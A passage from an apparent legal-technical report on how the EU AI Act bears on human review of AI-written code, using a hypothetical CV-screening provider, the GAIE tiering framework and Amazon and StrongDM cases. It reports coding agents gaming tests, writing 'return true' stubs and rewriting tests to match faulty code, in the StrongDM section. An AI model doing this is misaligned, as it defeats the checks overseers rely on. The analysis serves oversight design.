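One of the Commission's examples closely resembles a common way of handling pull requests. A second AI system reviews and edits AI-written articles, and a human editor then superficially checks the grammar before publication. The publisher cannot use the exception in this case. It also loses the exception if AI makes a substantive edit after the human review, however good that review was.

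The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) are not binding. The Commission approved their content on 20 July but left formal adoption until the translations were ready (European Commission, 2026). Their web page, last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted.

#### Proving that the review took place

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes what publishers that sign it should be able to show. Independent experts drew up the Code (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility, gives contact details, and describes the measures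 and staff they use to ensure review before publication.

Under the final Code, publishers must review each text they release unlabelled under the exception, but they can describe their review process in a general policy instead of documenting each review. An early draft would have required logs identifying the human reviewer and the date of approval, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*.

The law firm Reed Smith notes that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate in July 2026, but that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. If an authority asked about a particular article, a publisher with a good policy but no record of reviewing it might struggle to answer.

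#### Whether any of this covers source code

The guidelines address source code under a different duty, Article 50(2), which requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way. The European Commission excludes source code from this duty, including comments that form an integral part of the code, and its Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, repeats the exclusion. A coding agent's provider therefore does not have to mark the ranking function in this way.

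It is less clear whether the exclusion covers documentation. The law firm William Fry thinks it probably does not cover separate documentation or user-facing descriptions that the same tool writes.

The Commission's guidance on reviewed text under Article 50(4) does not mention source code. It would be hard to apply to code, because the duty covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and code mainly instructs a computer. The Commission lists fundamental rights among these matters, so an AI-written article on the provider's website about discrimination in hiring could fall under Article 50(4), but the ranking function discussed in the article would not.

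Article 50(4) cannot be the basis for a duty to review code, and reviewing code does not exempt a provider from any obligation under it. The labelling rule protects readers from deception, which is a different risk from the faults that code review protects users against. The guidelines are still the clearest official account of what "human review" means anywhere in the Act. If a provider tells an authority that people reviewed its code, the authority may well expect, similarly, that a knowledgeable person examined the substance and that no agent changed the code afterwards.

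### What full review proves

Full review of the CV-screening software is evidence that the provider took care during development. Article 17 requires procedures for controlling and checking development, and a provider that reviewed every change can show that it followed one. Article 99 also requires authorities setting a fine to consider whether the infringement was negligent and which technical and organisational measures the provider had taken. DLA Piper gives the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk requirements as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so a mitigating factor could save the provider a lot of money.

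However, care in development is not a complete defence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, applies strict liability to software and AI, according to DLA Piper. An injured person therefore does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, which would include a home flooded because of faulty pump software but probably not a lost chance of a job.

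Full review also cannot prove that people can oversee the system in use. An engineer can confirm from the code that the override function saves a new ranking position and that nothing overwrites it. But the provider has to watch recruiters use the software to learn whether they notice the override button, understand what a score of 82 means and feel free to disagree with it. If the ranking function contains a trained model, an engineer also cannot tell from the source code how it treats career breaks, because that depends on what the model learned from past applications.

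The Act does not require a provider to promise full review, and a false claim of full review may be worse than an honest account of partial review. If a provider tells an authority that engineers read every change, but its records show that they skipped the ten longest, it has failed to follow its own procedure and has given the authority incorrect information. DLA Piper reports that incorrect or misleading information can lead to a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

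### When partial review is defensible

"Commensurate" in Article 14(3) and "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4) apply to how recruiters oversee the finished software. A provider might quote these words as permission to review only part of its code, but strictly they give no such permission, because Article 14 contains no code review duty for them to reduce.

They do show that the Act expects effort to follow risk, and Article 9 applies the same idea to development. A defence of partial review could run as follows:

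1. Article 9 requires the provider to identify the risks of its system and adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against them.
2. Code review is one possible measure against risks that come from faults in the code.
3. Faults in some parts of the code create much more of this risk than faults in others.
4. The provider may therefore concentrate its reviewers on those parts, provided that it can justify judging the remaining risk acceptable.

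The argument is weakest at step 3. A change to the nightly recalculation might look like routine maintenance, yet it can undo every decision a recruiter made that day. If the provider does not know which parts of the code can affect which others, it cannot know that the unread code is low-risk. Coding agents make this harder to determine because one request can lead to edits across many files.

The criteria in Article 14(3) are risk, autonomy and context of use. They do not include the provider's workload, so a provider cannot justify reading only 30% of its changes by saying that its engineers lack time for more. Article 17(2) allows the quality management system to be proportionate to the provider's size, but the provider must still keep the degree of rigour and the level of protection that compliance requires. A ten-person company can have simpler forms and fewer meetings than a large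 one, but it cannot skip reviewing the override function because only two people know the code.

Risk can also change while the ranking code stays the same. If the provider adds a setting that sends rejection letters automatically, fewer people can notice a strange ranking. A provider that had been reviewing only a sample of changes to some part of the ranking code would then have to reconsider that approach.

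A provider can defend partial review if it used its risk assessment to choose what to read, made that choice before it knew which changes would cause trouble, and has another safeguard for the code it did not read. This is an inference from Articles 9 and 17, and no authority has yet confirmed or rejected it.

### GAIE as a rule for partial review

The argument above does not tell an engineer what to do with a particular pull request. Kang's framework, Governed AI-Assisted Engineering (GAIE), does. It sorts each task into one of the three tiers by a fixed rule, starting from four ratings:

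| Dimension | Possible ratings | Question for the CV-screening provider |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory impact | Strategic, non-strategic | Does the task affect a function that needs human oversight, such as the ranking? |
| Customer proximity | Direct, indirect, internal | Does it change something recruiters use themselves? |
| Reversibility | Irreversible, partial, full | Could the provider undo it without harming anyone? |
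| Data sensitivity | Personal, business, public | Does the agent work with applicants' personal data? |

For banks, regulators largely determine which functions are strategic. A CV-screening provider would have to write its own list, which could reasonably include the ranking, the log and the override function.

The algorithm then goes through these checks in order and stops at the first one that applies:

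1. If the task is strategic, it goes in Tier 1, where a person approves both the approach and the deployment.
2. If customer proximity is direct, it goes in Tier 2, where a person approves only the deployment.
3. If customer proximity is indirect, and the task either involves personal data or is irreversible, it goes in Tier 2.
4. If confidence in the ratings is below a set threshold, it goes in Tier 1.
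5. If the code is one step away from a strategic function in the dependency graph (a map of which parts of the software rely on which), it goes in Tier 1. If it is further away but still connected, it goes in Tier 2.
6. Otherwise, it goes in Tier 3, where no person approves anything in advance.

#### Testing the claimed properties

Kang makes three claims about the algorithm: raising a risk rating never reduces oversight; the algorithm does not assign too little oversight when the ratings are correct or when it detects that they are uncertain; and every task gets exactly one tier. The third claim is true because check 6 covers any remaining tasks. The first two are false for the algorithm as published because of the order of the checks.

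Suppose the agent changes a small function that calculates the time between two dates, which the ranking function uses to measure career breaks. The provider is confident that the date function is internal, involves no personal data and is easy to restore. Checks 1 to 4 don't apply, but check 5 puts the task in Tier 1 because the code is one step from the ranking.

Suppose the same function also shows recruiters how long each applicant has been waiting. Customer proximity rises from internal to direct, so check 2 applies and the task moves to Tier 2. Nobody has to approve the approach any more, even though a mistake could now mislead recruiters as well as distort the ranking.

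The same problem affects uncertain ratings. If a task changes the recruiter's screen and the provider isn't sure whether it also affects the ranking, check 2 sends it to Tier 2 before check 4 can send it to Tier 1. Kang's proof sketch wrongly assumes that low confidence always leads to Tier 1. Check 3 causes similar errors. If a task has indirect customer proximity and uncertain ratings, discovering that it involves personal data can lower its oversight from Tier 1 to Tier 2.

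The algorithm can also place a task in too low a tier. A script that permanently deletes old job applications is internal and irreversible, and it handles a lot of personal data. If the provider is confident in those ratings and the script has no connection to a strategic function, the algorithm puts it in Tier 3, although Kang describes that tier as only for tasks that are low-impact on every dimension.

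The provider can easily repair these faults by running all the checks, keeping the strictest result, and adding a check that puts irreversible changes to personal data in at least Tier 2. If confidence and dependencies stay the same, a higher risk rating can then never make the tier less strict. The repair doesn't help with the confident but wrong ratings that Kang warns about.

#### What evidence each tier produces

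In every tier, GAIE requires a log of the classification, a trace of how the agent generated the code, test results, security scans and monitoring records. Tiers 1 and 2 also require the reviewer's identity and a signed authorisation to deploy. Tier 1 further requires the reasons for approval and a record of any changes the reviewer made.

None of this shows that a person read the code. A Tier 2 approver could sign after looking only at a page of passing tests, which would be human approval but not code review. A provider that wants to use GAIE as a rule for partial review has to add a requirement that the approver read the change.

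GAIE also lets a type of task move to a less strict tier after at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, with no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from compliance staff. This is fairly weak evidence. Twenty clean deployments are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The rejection rate is even weaker evidence, since a reviewer who approves everything unread has a rejection rate of zero. Kang proposes tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers modify the code, which would help expose unread approvals, but neither measure is a condition for the move.

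#### How much speed it preserves

Kang uses a model with assumed inputs to estimate that GAIE retains 84% to 97% of the speed of ungoverned coding agents. In the central case, 70% of tasks are in Tier 3 and run at 98% of full speed, 20% are in Tier 2 at 85%, and 10% are in Tier 1 at 55%, for a weighted average of 91%.

That average is correct if the percentages are shares of working time, but Kang calls them shares of volume. If they are shares of equally large tasks that a team does one after another, the slow tasks take up a larger share of the time than of the volume, and the central estimate is about 88%, with a range of 78% to 96%.

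The mix of tasks matters more than the choice of average. A bank has plenty of internal tools, but a company whose only product is a high-risk AI system may have a far larger share of sensitive code. With 40% of tasks in Tier 1 and 30% in each of the other two, Kang's formula gives 77%.

Kang also matches Article 14 with "Tier 1 for high-risk", which confuses approving code with overseeing a system in use. Taken literally, this would put every change to the CV-screening software in the strictest tier, even a typo fix on a help page. The central speed estimate would then fall to 55%.

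### Rules that require review of the code itself

Some rules outside the AI Act come closer to requiring code review. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a private standard that card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card data. Under Requirement 6.2.3 of version 4.0.1 (June 2024), these businesses must review their custom software before release to find and correct potential vulnerabilities.

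The requirement covers all custom software within the standard's scope, so a company can't satisfy it by reviewing a sample. The review can be manual, automated or both, so a company can cover all its code without anyone reading it. For a manual review, requirement 6.2.3.1 also says that the reviewer must not be the author and must know about code review and secure coding, and that management must approve the change before release. When an agent wrote the code, the cautious reading is to treat the developer who prompted it as the author and have someone else review it.

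The page where employers pay the CV-screening provider's invoices has almost nothing to do with Article 14. But if it handles card data, it may be the only part of the product for which a written rule specifically requires code review.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most software products that can connect to a device or network. It requires manufacturers to carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security. As adopted, its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of the others apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems do. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces practical guidance for manufacturers.

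This duty concerns the security of the product, which a manufacturer can review by reading code, examining the design or hiring people to attack the software. The law does not specify how much of the code a person must read. The word "regular" also implies that reviews recur over the product's life, whereas an engineer normally reviews a change once, before it is merged. A company could therefore review every change and still breach this duty if it never tested the finished product again.

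The Cyber Resilience Act may not apply to the CV-screening software if employers use it only through a website, but it would probably apply to an app that recruiters install. If it applies, its Article 12 treats a high-risk AI system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act when the system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. Security reviews can therefore have legal weight under the AI Act, but only for cybersecurity. They would not show that the ranking is accurate or that the override function works.

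### Which parts of the CV-screening software need full review

One defensible way to divide the CV-screening software's code between full and partial review is by how a fault could affect applicants and the recruiters' control over the system. This division is a judgement based on the risk assessment, and the Act does not prescribe it.

| Part of the software | Review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking function and nightly recalculation | Full | A fault can disadvantage applicants who have no way to notice it |
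| Override function, stop button and queue of rejection letters | Full, with a second reviewer | Recruiters rely on them when something else has gone wrong |
| Log and on-screen explanations | Full | Recruiters need them to spot and interpret errors |
| Shared code that these functions use, such as the date calculation | Full | A small edit can change every ranking |
| Export to employers' own HR software | Full if it carries rankings, otherwise a sample | It could drop a recruiter's override on the way |
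| Invoice page | A sample, unless PCI DSS requires more | A fault costs money but should not affect applicants |
| Help pages and menu translations | A sample | Most faults are visible and easy to correct |

The provider should sort changes by what they can affect rather than by folder name. A translation is normally harmless, but if the agent translates the stop button's label as "pause", a recruiter may believe that the rejection letters will resume by themselves. The provider should therefore group that translation with changes to the stop button itself.

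Mixed changes are another problem. If the agent submits 600 lines, of which 50 affect the ranking, a reviewer might read only those 50. This is reasonable if the reviewer can be sure the other 550 don't, but checking that may take as long as reading them. It is usually better to ask the agent to resubmit the two parts separately.

For the sampled parts, the provider should pick changes at random so that it can estimate how many faults remain in the unread ones. It should also check whether each sampled change was in the right category. Suppose a reviewer opens a change to the help pages and finds that the agent also edited the date calculation. As well as correcting that change, the provider would have to search the unread changes for edits to the protected functions and review every one it finds, because other changes to the ranking may have escaped full review through the same sorting failure.

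## Justification and alternative mitigations when no person reviews the code

Suppose the provider of the CV-screening software decides that nobody will read the coding agent's changes to the logging function. No article of the AI Act forbids this or requires a provider to justify the lack of code review. The provider's duties to manage risk, prevent faults and control quality would still make it hard to leave the decision unexplained.

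### How the Act leads to a justification

The argument has six steps, some of which are in the Act's text and some of which are inferences from it.

1. **Text.** Article 9(2) requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks and adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against them, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page.
2. **Inference.** A fault in the agent's code can create such a risk. If the log names the wrong person, for example, it can hide a pattern of discrimination.
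3. **Text, with some inference.** Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce risks through design and development, control the risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The article doesn't call this an order of priority. But the second measure applies only to risks that "cannot be eliminated", which implies that design comes first.
4. **Text.** The measures against faults that Article 15(4) requires may include backups and fail-safe plans, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Besides procedures for checking design and development, the provider's quality management system needs an accountability framework for management and staff, as the European Commission's *Article 17* page shows.
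5. **Inference.** Code review is a common way to do much of this. A provider that drops it needs other measures that bring the risk down to an acceptable level.
6. **Recital.** The provider should "document and explain the choices made" when it selects its measures, according to the European Commission's *Recital 65* page. Recitals help to interpret the Act but do not create duties by themselves.

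Most engineers would expect a person to review the code, so a provider that skips this review needs other safeguards to replace it. The provider can hardly explain why those safeguards are enough without discussing the missing review. It could fairly argue that the recital calls for reasons for the measures it chose, not for every measure it rejected, but this applies only to unusual measures, such as hiring a third reviewer.

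Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible". The more plausible reading is that the provider may not skip an easy measure that would clearly lower the risk. A stricter reading would create a duty to review code, because reading a 50-line function is always technically feasible. Taken literally, the phrase would also require a second reader, and then a third. Article 9 limits this demand by requiring "adequate" design and "appropriate" measures, and Article 9(4) refers to an appropriate balance in the measures.

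*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes using a principle from safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable", to interpret acceptable risk. Under this principle, an organisation normally takes a precaution unless the expense and effort are grossly out of proportion to the benefit. This gives much more support to reading a short function that controls something important than to reading 200,000 lines of translated help text.

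Article 9 limits a provider's justification in two ways. The remaining risk has to be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall, so an excellent ranking function doesn't make up for a stop button that fails. The provider also has to test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand, so it can't decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results.

### What a sufficient justification contains

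The Act does not prescribe a form for the justification. As a matter of good practice, it should answer eight questions:

1. **Which code does nobody review?** "Low-risk code" is too vague, because two engineers could disagree about whether a change belongs to it. The provider should name the functions and the period.
2. **Why not?** The reason has to concern this code in particular.
3. **What could go wrong, and for whom?**
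4. **Which of these failures would a reviewer probably have caught?**
5. **What catches them now?** Each failure needs a safeguard, with evidence that the safeguard works.
6. **What risk remains?**
7. **Who accepted it?** This should be a named person who could have ordered a review instead, and preferably not the developer whose deadline depends on skipping it.
8. **When does the decision lapse?** The provider should set a date and list events that end the decision earlier, such as a new version of the agent or an incident.

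The fourth question is the easiest to skip. A provider can write that it relies on tests, security scans and monitoring without noticing that none of these would reveal that the agent misread the request.

A provider cannot justify skipping review just by saying that the agent writes more code than people can read, or that review is expensive. Both reasons apply equally to the code for the stop button and the code for the help pages. Cost can support a justification if the provider shows how it uses the time it saves, for instance by giving 20 hours of review to the override function instead of the logging function.

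"The agent rarely makes mistakes" is a better reason for skipping human review if the provider has measured the agent's error rate on similar code. The provider can't use a general error rate from research instead. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found both improvements and risks, with results that varied with the wording of the prompt, the description of the task and the developer's expertise.

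### Layered supervision

In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners about how their teams supervise AI-written code. Review had become the bottleneck, and one software architect estimated that reviewing an AI-written implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it.

The teams had responded by spreading the work over three layers:

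- **Preventive guardrails** guide the agent before it writes anything. They include detailed specifications and files of standing instructions, but the agent may ignore them.
- **Executable guardrails** check the finished code automatically, for instance with tests or with rules that stop the build if the code breaks them.
- **Human oversight** covers what the teams can't automate, such as whether a change fits the rest of the system and whether anyone will be able to maintain it.

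The architect's team spent about two thirds of its time refining specifications. An engineer at a digital agency wanted to turn every relevant rule into an automatic check so reviewers could concentrate on context.

Several interviewees worried about what Stolze and Strässle call false correctness, where code works and looks sensible but nobody can explain why it was written that way. One team let AI-written changes pile up for several months without enough review and eventually had to throw away a substantial feature and rebuild it.

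None of the five interviewees favoured fully autonomous development, but they didn't want all code scrutinised equally. The architect thought a short-lived prototype might not need line-by-line understanding, but that someone must understand every statement in a database migration. The interviews therefore give some support for leaving selected code unread, but not for leaving a whole product unread.

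This is a small study, mostly about Swiss and Central European practice, and one of the five interviewees is also a co-author. It describes what teams do but does not measure how many defects each layer catches. A provider can use its three layers but still needs its own evidence that they work.

### Checks that find faults before release

#### Tests

A test runs the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests catch faults on inputs someone thought of, and rerunning them catches the same faults if a later change brings them back, which a reviewer who read the code once can't do. Tests miss faults on other inputs and any misunderstanding in the expected results.

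StrongDM, which makes access management software, has documented what a team can achieve with tests and no code review. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), written by the company's chief technology officer, describes a three-person AI team, founded in July 2025, whose rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. According to StrongDM, people still define what the software should do, which situations it has to handle and which constraints matter.

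Ordinary tests weren't enough. The agents found that a function consisting of `return true` can pass a narrowly written test while doing nothing useful. They could also rewrite a test to match faulty code. The team made three changes:

1. It wrote scenarios that describe how a customer would use the software from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase.
2. It replaced "all tests pass" with a measure called satisfaction, the fraction of observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. A language model often makes that judgement.
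3. It built working replicas of outside services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour and try out failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

Simon Willison, a programmer who had seen a demonstration before StrongDM published its account, classed the approach as a "Dark Factory", in which no person even looks at the code (Willison, 2026). McCarthy's account covers the AI team, so StrongDM may also sell software that doesn't come from the factory. It includes no defect rate. The account is good evidence that agents exploit weak tests and that a team can work without code review, but not that the resulting software is safe.

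For the CV-screening software, one hidden scenario might be that a recruiter moves an applicant on Monday, a new application arrives overnight, and the recruiter returns on Tuesday. The provider can also cause faults on purpose, for example by cutting the database connection halfway through an override and checking which position was saved. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches Article 15 with controlled fault injection in production-like environments, among other methods.

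#### Static analysis

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They find known security flaws, unused code and violations of written rules, and they check every line of every change at almost no cost. In Stolze and Strässle's interviews, some teams had extended these tools to detect duplicated code and breaches of the intended architecture.

Static analysis could have stopped the nightly recalculation from overwriting a recruiter's saved positions if the provider had set a rule that only the override function may write to them. But someone has to think of the rule first. Static analysis also can't verify that the business logic is right, since code that penalises career breaks may break no rule.

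#### Review by another AI

An AI reviewer can read every change, compare it with the request and comment on logic that no fixed rule covers. It may lack business knowledge that nobody wrote down, and it can't take responsibility for accepting a risk.

Anthropic estimates that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the past bugs that had escaped every other check. This measures what an AI reviewer adds to the existing process. A provider that removes human review instead needs to know how many defects the AI reviewer will catch among those its engineers used to catch. That share could be much higher or lower than a third.

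In He and colleagues' study of a company, reverts did not become more common as AI review spread and human review declined. This is encouraging, but the company changed many things at once, and people still reviewed about two thirds of the changes at the end of the study.

#### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every possible input, which no number of tests can do. An engineer or an AI system writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what the code should do, and a mathematical proof that the code always does it. A small, trusted program then checks each step of the proof. If the proof passes, nobody has to read the code to know that it meets the specification, regardless of whether a person or an AI system wrote the code or the proof.

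People then have to check the specification. For the override function, the provider might write:

> If a recruiter moves an applicant to position *p*, the applicant stays at position *p* until a recruiter moves that applicant again.

This would rule out the nightly overwrite. But suppose one recruiter moves Anna to position 10 and another then moves Ben there. If that pushes Anna down to 11, the software violates the specification, although nobody would call that a bug. Someone has to decide whether Anna or Ben takes priority, and whether the recruiter who moved Anna should get a warning. The specification also doesn't cover the exported list that some employers use instead of the screen, so software proven to meet it could still export Anna's old position.

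The main attraction of proof is that three lines of specification are far easier to examine than 600 lines of code. However, if a person approves the specification without thinking about Anna and Ben, the approval is still nominal, only now it is of the specification rather than the code. A proof also depends on assumptions about the database and other surrounding software. It can't show that recruiters will notice the override button, or that a ranking model trained on past decisions is fair.

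#### Measuring the checks

A provider can use planted defects to test automated checks, just as it can to test human reviewers. If the checks catch all 60 planted defects, the provider can say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of defects of that kind. In keeping with Article 9(8), it should set the passing score before the test. People outside the team that built the checks should choose the defects, because a team that forgot about overnight applications when writing the checks will probably also overlook them when choosing defects.

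### When the same model writes the code, the tests and the review

If a provider's checks fail independently, it can multiply their miss rates to estimate the share of defects that escape all of them. For example, if tests miss 40% of defects and an AI reviewer misses 50%, 20% would escape both. But the checks are unlikely to fail independently when the same model writes the code, writes the tests and reviews the code.

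Suppose the code contains 100 defects, and 30 of them come from the model's misreading of the request. The model writes tests that match its misreading and then approves the code for the same reason, so both checks miss all 30. The tests still miss 40 defects in total and the reviewer still misses 50, but the number that escape both is much higher:

| Checks | Escaped defects if the checks fail independently | Escaped defects if 30 come from a shared misreading |
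|---|---|---|
| Tests | 40 | 40 |
| Tests and one AI review | 20 | 33 |
| Tests and two AI reviews | 10 | 31 |

The second review removes only about two more defects, because nearly all the remaining ones come from the misreading. The provider would do much better to have a person write hidden scenarios from the original request. If these caught half of the misreadings and nothing else, escaped defects after tests and one AI review would drop from 33 to about 18.

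Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) criticizes StrongDM's satisfaction measure on the grounds that testing someone else's code is useful because the tester makes different assumptions and overlooks different things. These differences shrink when the same kind of technology writes and evaluates the code.

Using another company's model for the review may help, but the result also depends on the information each model receives. Two models given the same ambiguous sentence may well misinterpret it in the same way. A reviewing model that works from the contract with the employer, without access to the first model's plan, is more likely to detect the mistake.

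### Safeguards that limit the damage

#### Restricted permissions

Permissions determine which data and systems a piece of software, or the agent that writes it, can access. They can make some failures impossible, although they don't find defects. For example, a logging function that can write only to the log cannot change an applicant's rank, however badly the agent wrote it.

Someone has to set the permissions correctly, though. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had broader permissions than expected, and a service that shows customers their cloud costs went down in one region. The Financial Times reported that the company's coding agent Kiro was involved. Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" rather than AI and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. In the Financial Times report, quoted by The Stack, a senior employee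 said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention and called such outages "entirely foreseeable".

These accounts are compatible, since the permissions were too broad and an unsupervised agent could use them. A provider that relies on restricted permissions instead of code review should therefore have a person check the permissions, and should prevent the agent from changing them.

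#### Staged release

In a staged release, the provider gives a new version to a few customers first and watches for problems. This can reveal faults that appear only with real data and users.

If recruiters in the first group make 200 overrides in a week, a fault that affects 1% of overrides has an 87% chance of occurring at least once (1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87). For a fault that affects 0.1% of overrides, the chance is 18%. The chance of detection is lower in both cases because somebody also has to notice the fault.

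The people in the first group of a staged release are real applicants, and a faulty ranking harms them as much as it would harm anyone else. Article 9(8) also requires testing before the system goes on the market, so a staged release can supplement that testing but can't replace it.

#### Monitoring and rollback

Monitoring checks for problems after release, and a rollback restores the previous version. Together they work well when a failure is obvious and the provider can undo its effects. When Amazon's retail website failed for six hours in March 2026, the problem was obvious because shoppers couldn't check out. But if a recruiter's override disappears, the system produces no error message, so monitoring may miss the failure.

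A rollback also restores only the software, so it cannot recall 400 rejection letters that went out after the stop button failed. The Act already requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, so "we monitor the system" adds little to a justification. The provider has to show that its monitoring would detect the particular failure, for instance by comparing each applicant's position every morning with the last position a recruiter chose for them.

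### Amazon's added approvals

After the December incident, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that before then, Amazon's own Kiro users did not always have a colleague review the AI's output. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer. A colleague could also approve access to a live system without reading what the agent is about to run, so approving access does not ensure code review.

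A second set of changes followed the retail outages in March, but Amazon disputes much of the reporting about them. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents in one week. An internal document prepared for a meeting had first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer series of incidents, but the reference was deleted before the meeting. According to CNBC, senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for the most critical parts of the store.

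The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*). Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. It also says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

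NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews for each change. Both this report and Amazon's denial could be true if the rule applied to all changes to those systems, whether or not anyone had used AI.

Amazon has confirmed that it added a human check after one incident that reportedly involved an agent. The public evidence doesn't show that unread AI-written code caused the retail outages. The wiki incident also shows that human involvement can fail, since a person passed the mistake from the AI tool to the website.

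### Is line-by-line review obsolete?

McCarthy and Mechanical Orchard's *The Software Dark Factory* argue that people no longer need to read code. Mechanical Orchard, which modernises old business software, sets two conditions: the company has to know what it wants, and how it will prove that it got it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Users care about what software does, not what its code looks like.
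2. A company can now check behaviour thousands of times an hour, far faster than anyone can read.
3. Human reviewers get tired and miss defects anyway.
4. People should therefore spend their time on specifications and scenarios.

Mechanical Orchard's conditions are easiest to meet in its own work of replacing old systems, because the old system's output shows what the new one should produce for almost any input. A provider can run both versions side by side and investigate every difference. A provider writing a new override function has no old version to compare it with.

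A Stanford Law School article argues the opposite, mainly on grounds of accountability. If an access management system fails because of an error no person saw, it's unclear whether the engineers, the AI company or the seller should answer for it. If a customer asks how the company built the software, auditors have no method for assessing the answer. Warranty terms don't help, since vendors use much the same disclaimers as they did when engineers reviewed the code. The article accepts that agents may write better code than people, but its main concern is that when the code fails, nobody will know why or be able to fix it.

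The AI Act leaves less doubt about who is legally responsible than this suggests. A provider has the same duties whether its engineers read every line of code or none, and it can't pass those duties to the coding agent. Code review doesn't guarantee accountability, since a reviewer may approve code without properly checking it.

The worry about diagnosis is harder to answer. Stolze and Strässle cite conflicting evidence on whether AI-assisted code becomes hard to maintain. An experiment with 151 professional developers found no significant difference in how easily other developers could build on it, while a study of 302,600 AI-attributed code submissions found that quality problems persisted and accumulated. An engineer they interviewed suggests, as a compromise, skipping full comprehension but keeping the logs, diagrams and other tools that let someone work out what happened when they need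 to. A provider could test this by deliberately breaking an unread function and timing how long an engineer takes to find the cause.

Neither position fits all of the CV-screening software. The case against reading code is strongest where an independent source can show the right result and the provider can correct a wrong one, and weakest where a fault goes undetected and its effects are permanent.

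### A justification for the logging function

The logging function is one of the parts that should get full review by default. A provider that wants to make an exception could write something like this:

> From 1 March to 31 August 2028, no person reviews the coding agent's changes to the logging function. Two engineers wrote the list of events to record, and the agent cannot change it. We chose this function because it copies events into a fixed format and we can compare every entry with an independent record. We are using the time saved for a second review of the override function. The log could omit an event, name the wrong user or include personal data that does not belong there, and a crash could interrupt the ranking. A reviewer would probably have caught a wrong user name, unnecessary personal data and some omissions. To catch such errors without a reviewer, the database keeps its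 own record of every change to a ranking, which neither the agent nor the logging function can alter. Each hour, a program written by another team compares the log with this record and alerts the engineer on duty to any difference. A filter rejects any field that is not on the approved list. The logging function can write only to the log, and it runs separately from the ranking. We required the checks to catch at least 57 of 60 planted defects, and they caught all 60. A wrong entry could still mislead a recruiter for about an hour, or longer if the engineer responds late, but we can correct it from the database record. Both records take user names from the login system, so an error there would appear in both. The head of product safety, who could have ordered a full review, accepted the remaining risk. This exemption lapses on 31 August 2028, or earlier if we change the agent, use the log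 for a new purpose or find an error that the checks missed.

The hourly comparison would catch the earlier defect, in which the log attributed the nightly recalculation to a recruiter, as long as the recalculation has its own database account. The entry about the login system makes the justification more credible because it is an admitted failure that would affect both records.

An authority could still object that an hour is too long, or ask why nobody had read a function that an engineer could read in a morning. The provider would at least have an answer for each failure, and the authority could check it.

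### Why the same reasons fail for the override function

Suppose the provider copies the document and replaces "logging" with "override". The reasons no longer hold:

| Reason | Logging function | Override function |
|---|---|---|
| The task is simple | It copies events into a fixed format | It has to work with new applications, the nightly recalculation and other recruiters' overrides |
| An independent record shows the right result | The database records what happened | The database shows where an applicant is, but not where the applicant should be after two recruiters' choices conflict |
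| Permissions keep faults away from the ranking | It can write only to the log | Its purpose is to change the ranking |
| The provider can correct faults later | It can rebuild the entry | The employer may already have rejected the applicant |
| Another control remains | Recruiters can still override a ranking | The control itself has failed |

The test result doesn't apply to the override function either. The engineers could list nearly everything that might go wrong with a log entry, so the 60 planted defects covered the likely failures fairly well. But the override function fails through combinations of events, and people can plant only the combinations they have thought of.

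Confirming that the function exists would not be enough either. Buscemi and colleagues distinguish controls, such as procedures and documentation, from tests of how a system behaves. They list manual override as a control, for which an assessor confirms that a person can take over the system at any time. An assessor who checked this by clicking the button and watching the applicant move up the list would have approved the version that lost every override overnight.

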